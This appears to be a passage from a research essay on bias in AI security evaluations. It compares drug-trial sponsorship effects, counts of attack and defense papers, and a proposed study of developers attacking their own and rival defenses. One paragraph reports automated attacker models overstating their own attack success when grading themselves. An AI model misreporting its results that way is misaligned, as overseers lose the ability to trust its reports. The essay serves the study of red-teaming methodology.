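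Other fields don't give a consistent answer either. Selective publication explains a large part of the sponsorship effect in drug trials, which suggests that a sponsor's stake has its effect mainly after the trial is run. But an article in ProMarket reports that the effect is larger for drugs with more distinctive side effects, which can reveal to doctors which drug a patient is taking. The article concludes that sponsorship influences the doctors overseeing the trial. A developer attacking her own defense always knows whose it is, so this influence could be stronger in AI security.

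In psychotherapy trials, Dragioti and colleagues found a relative odds ratio of 1.25 when the researcher with the allegiance was the first or last author, positions that usually go to the people most responsible for the work, and 1.58 when that researcher was a middle author. If a personal stake were the main cause, one would expect the higher ratio for first and last authors, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out that pattern.

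### Bias on the attackers' side

Security researchers can build a reputation by breaking defenses, so they also have a stake in the results. Youqian Zhang (2026) argues in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that the field holds attacks and defenses to unequal standards. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favorable conditions, but reviewers expect a defense to work across many models and attackers without making the system less useful. For example, attacks that reconstruct private training data are often strongest when the model learns from one example at a time, while a defense has to work in more realistic conditions.

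To show that the field favors attacks, Zhang classified the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and counted 644 on attacks and 518 on defenses. The imbalance was greater at security conferences (189 to 90) than at AI conferences and journals (332 to 297). Eleven of the 16 reviews cited more attacks than defenses, but the overall ratio depends heavily on which reviews are in the sample. If a paper is counted once for each review that cites it, there are 1.4 attack papers for every defense paper. Removing the review that cites the most attacks lowers this ratio to 1.1, and removing the one that cites the most defenses raises it to 1.9.

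Some of the inequality Zhang describes is logical, because one successful attack disproves the claim that a defense stops every attack, while no number of failed attacks can prove it. The standard becomes unfair when people conclude more than this from a single break. An attack that takes hundreds of queries and uses the detector's private scores shows that the defense isn't completely secure, but it is little evidence of how many ordinary attackers the defense would stop. Zhang also concedes that researchers in a young field may need to learn how systems fail before they can protect them.

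Failed attacks are probably harder to publish than successful ones. Suppose that outsiders retest 100 defenses and break 60. If they publish 54 of the 60 breaks and 8 of the 40 failures, readers will see 62 retests, and the defense will have been broken in 87% of them. Nobody knows the real proportions, because AI security has no equivalent of the FDA's files on unpublished drug trials. Some retesters have reduced this problem by reporting results for every defense they chose, but they could still choose defenses that looked easy to break.

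Later accounts can also make the typical drop in accuracy sound larger than it was. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, reports that the large retest of image classifiers found lower accuracy in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. That is accurate, but only 13 of the 49 models without randomness lost more than 10 points, and half lost less than 4.

Automated attackers can overstate their success when they grade themselves. In the Lasso Security experiment, attacking models graded 303 of their attacks as successful, but 155 of those had failed, and they missed 30 that had worked. According to bdtechtalks, the models' own grades would have given a success rate of about 42% when the true rate was 25%. That is an odds ratio of 2.2, slightly larger than the gap between designers' and independent tests of violence risk tools. The models had no money or career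 at stake, so results can favor the tester even without a motive. Nasr and colleagues avoided this problem by checking their attacks by hand, and Jain and colleagues by using fixed rules.

### A study that would isolate allegiance

As of December 2026, no published study of AI defenses appears to change the tester's stake while keeping everything else the same. Existing results can't easily substitute for such a study. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies and found them hard to compare because their measures differ and adaptive testing is limited. The closest model is from medicine, where Oostrom compared trials of the same pairs of drugs under different funders.

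An equivalent study for AI would have the developers of two defenses each attack both, along with teams that have no stake in either. The attack success rates might look like this:

| Attackers | Defense A | Defense B |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of A | 10% | 40% |
| Developers of B | 30% | 20% |
| Teams with no stake | 25% | 35% |

The developers average 15% against their own defenses and 35% against each other's. Each team and each defense counts once in both averages, so differences in the teams' general skill and in the strength of the defenses cancel out. The 20-point gap is the combined effect of protecting one's own defense and wanting a rival's to fail. The teams without a stake average 30%, which suggests that 15 of the 20 points come from developers going easy on their own defenses and 5 from extra effort against the rival's. This split assumes that the neutral teams are as skilled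 as the developers.

Every team would attack the same version of each defense, on the same model, with the same goals and number of queries. Each would get the code, the documentation, and time to study them. Developers would still know their own defense better, which should help them break it, so the study might underestimate the effect of allegiance.

People choose which defense to build, so researchers can't randomly assign the stake developers have in their own work, but they can randomly assign a financial one. They could recruit experienced attackers, give them all the same defense to attack, and randomly offer half of them a bonus if the defense does well. The other half would get a fixed payment equal to the first group's average pay. This would measure the effect of a financial stake but not of belief in one's own work.

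The study would need many teams, because attackers differ so much. With a standard deviation of 6 points, as in the competition, about 7 teams per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect. Detecting a 5-point effect would take about 25 teams per group, and a 3-point effect, the size of the gap for MetaSecAlign under static attacks, would take about 65. Testing each team on several defenses would reduce these numbers. Most retests compare one developer with one outside team, so they can't detect effects of this size.

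Stopping too early is one of the likeliest ways for a developer's stake to affect the results, and requiring every team to use its full budget would also hide it. Half of the teams should therefore have to use all their queries, while the other half should be allowed to stop when they think they have done enough. If a stake lowers attack success only among teams allowed to stop early, the remedy is a minimum budget. If it lowers attack success in both halves, developers are also choosing or designing weaker attacks, and outside attackers would be needed.

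Before the first attack, the organizers would register the defenses, budgets, scoring rules and main comparison, and commit to publishing every result. Code would score the attacks wherever possible, and people who don't know which team wrote an attack would judge the rest. Because every result would be published, the study couldn't measure how much selective publication contributes to the inflation. For that, developers would have to log every test of a defense with an outside body from the start. Researchers could then compare the full record with the published papers, as Turner and colleagues did with the FDA's files.
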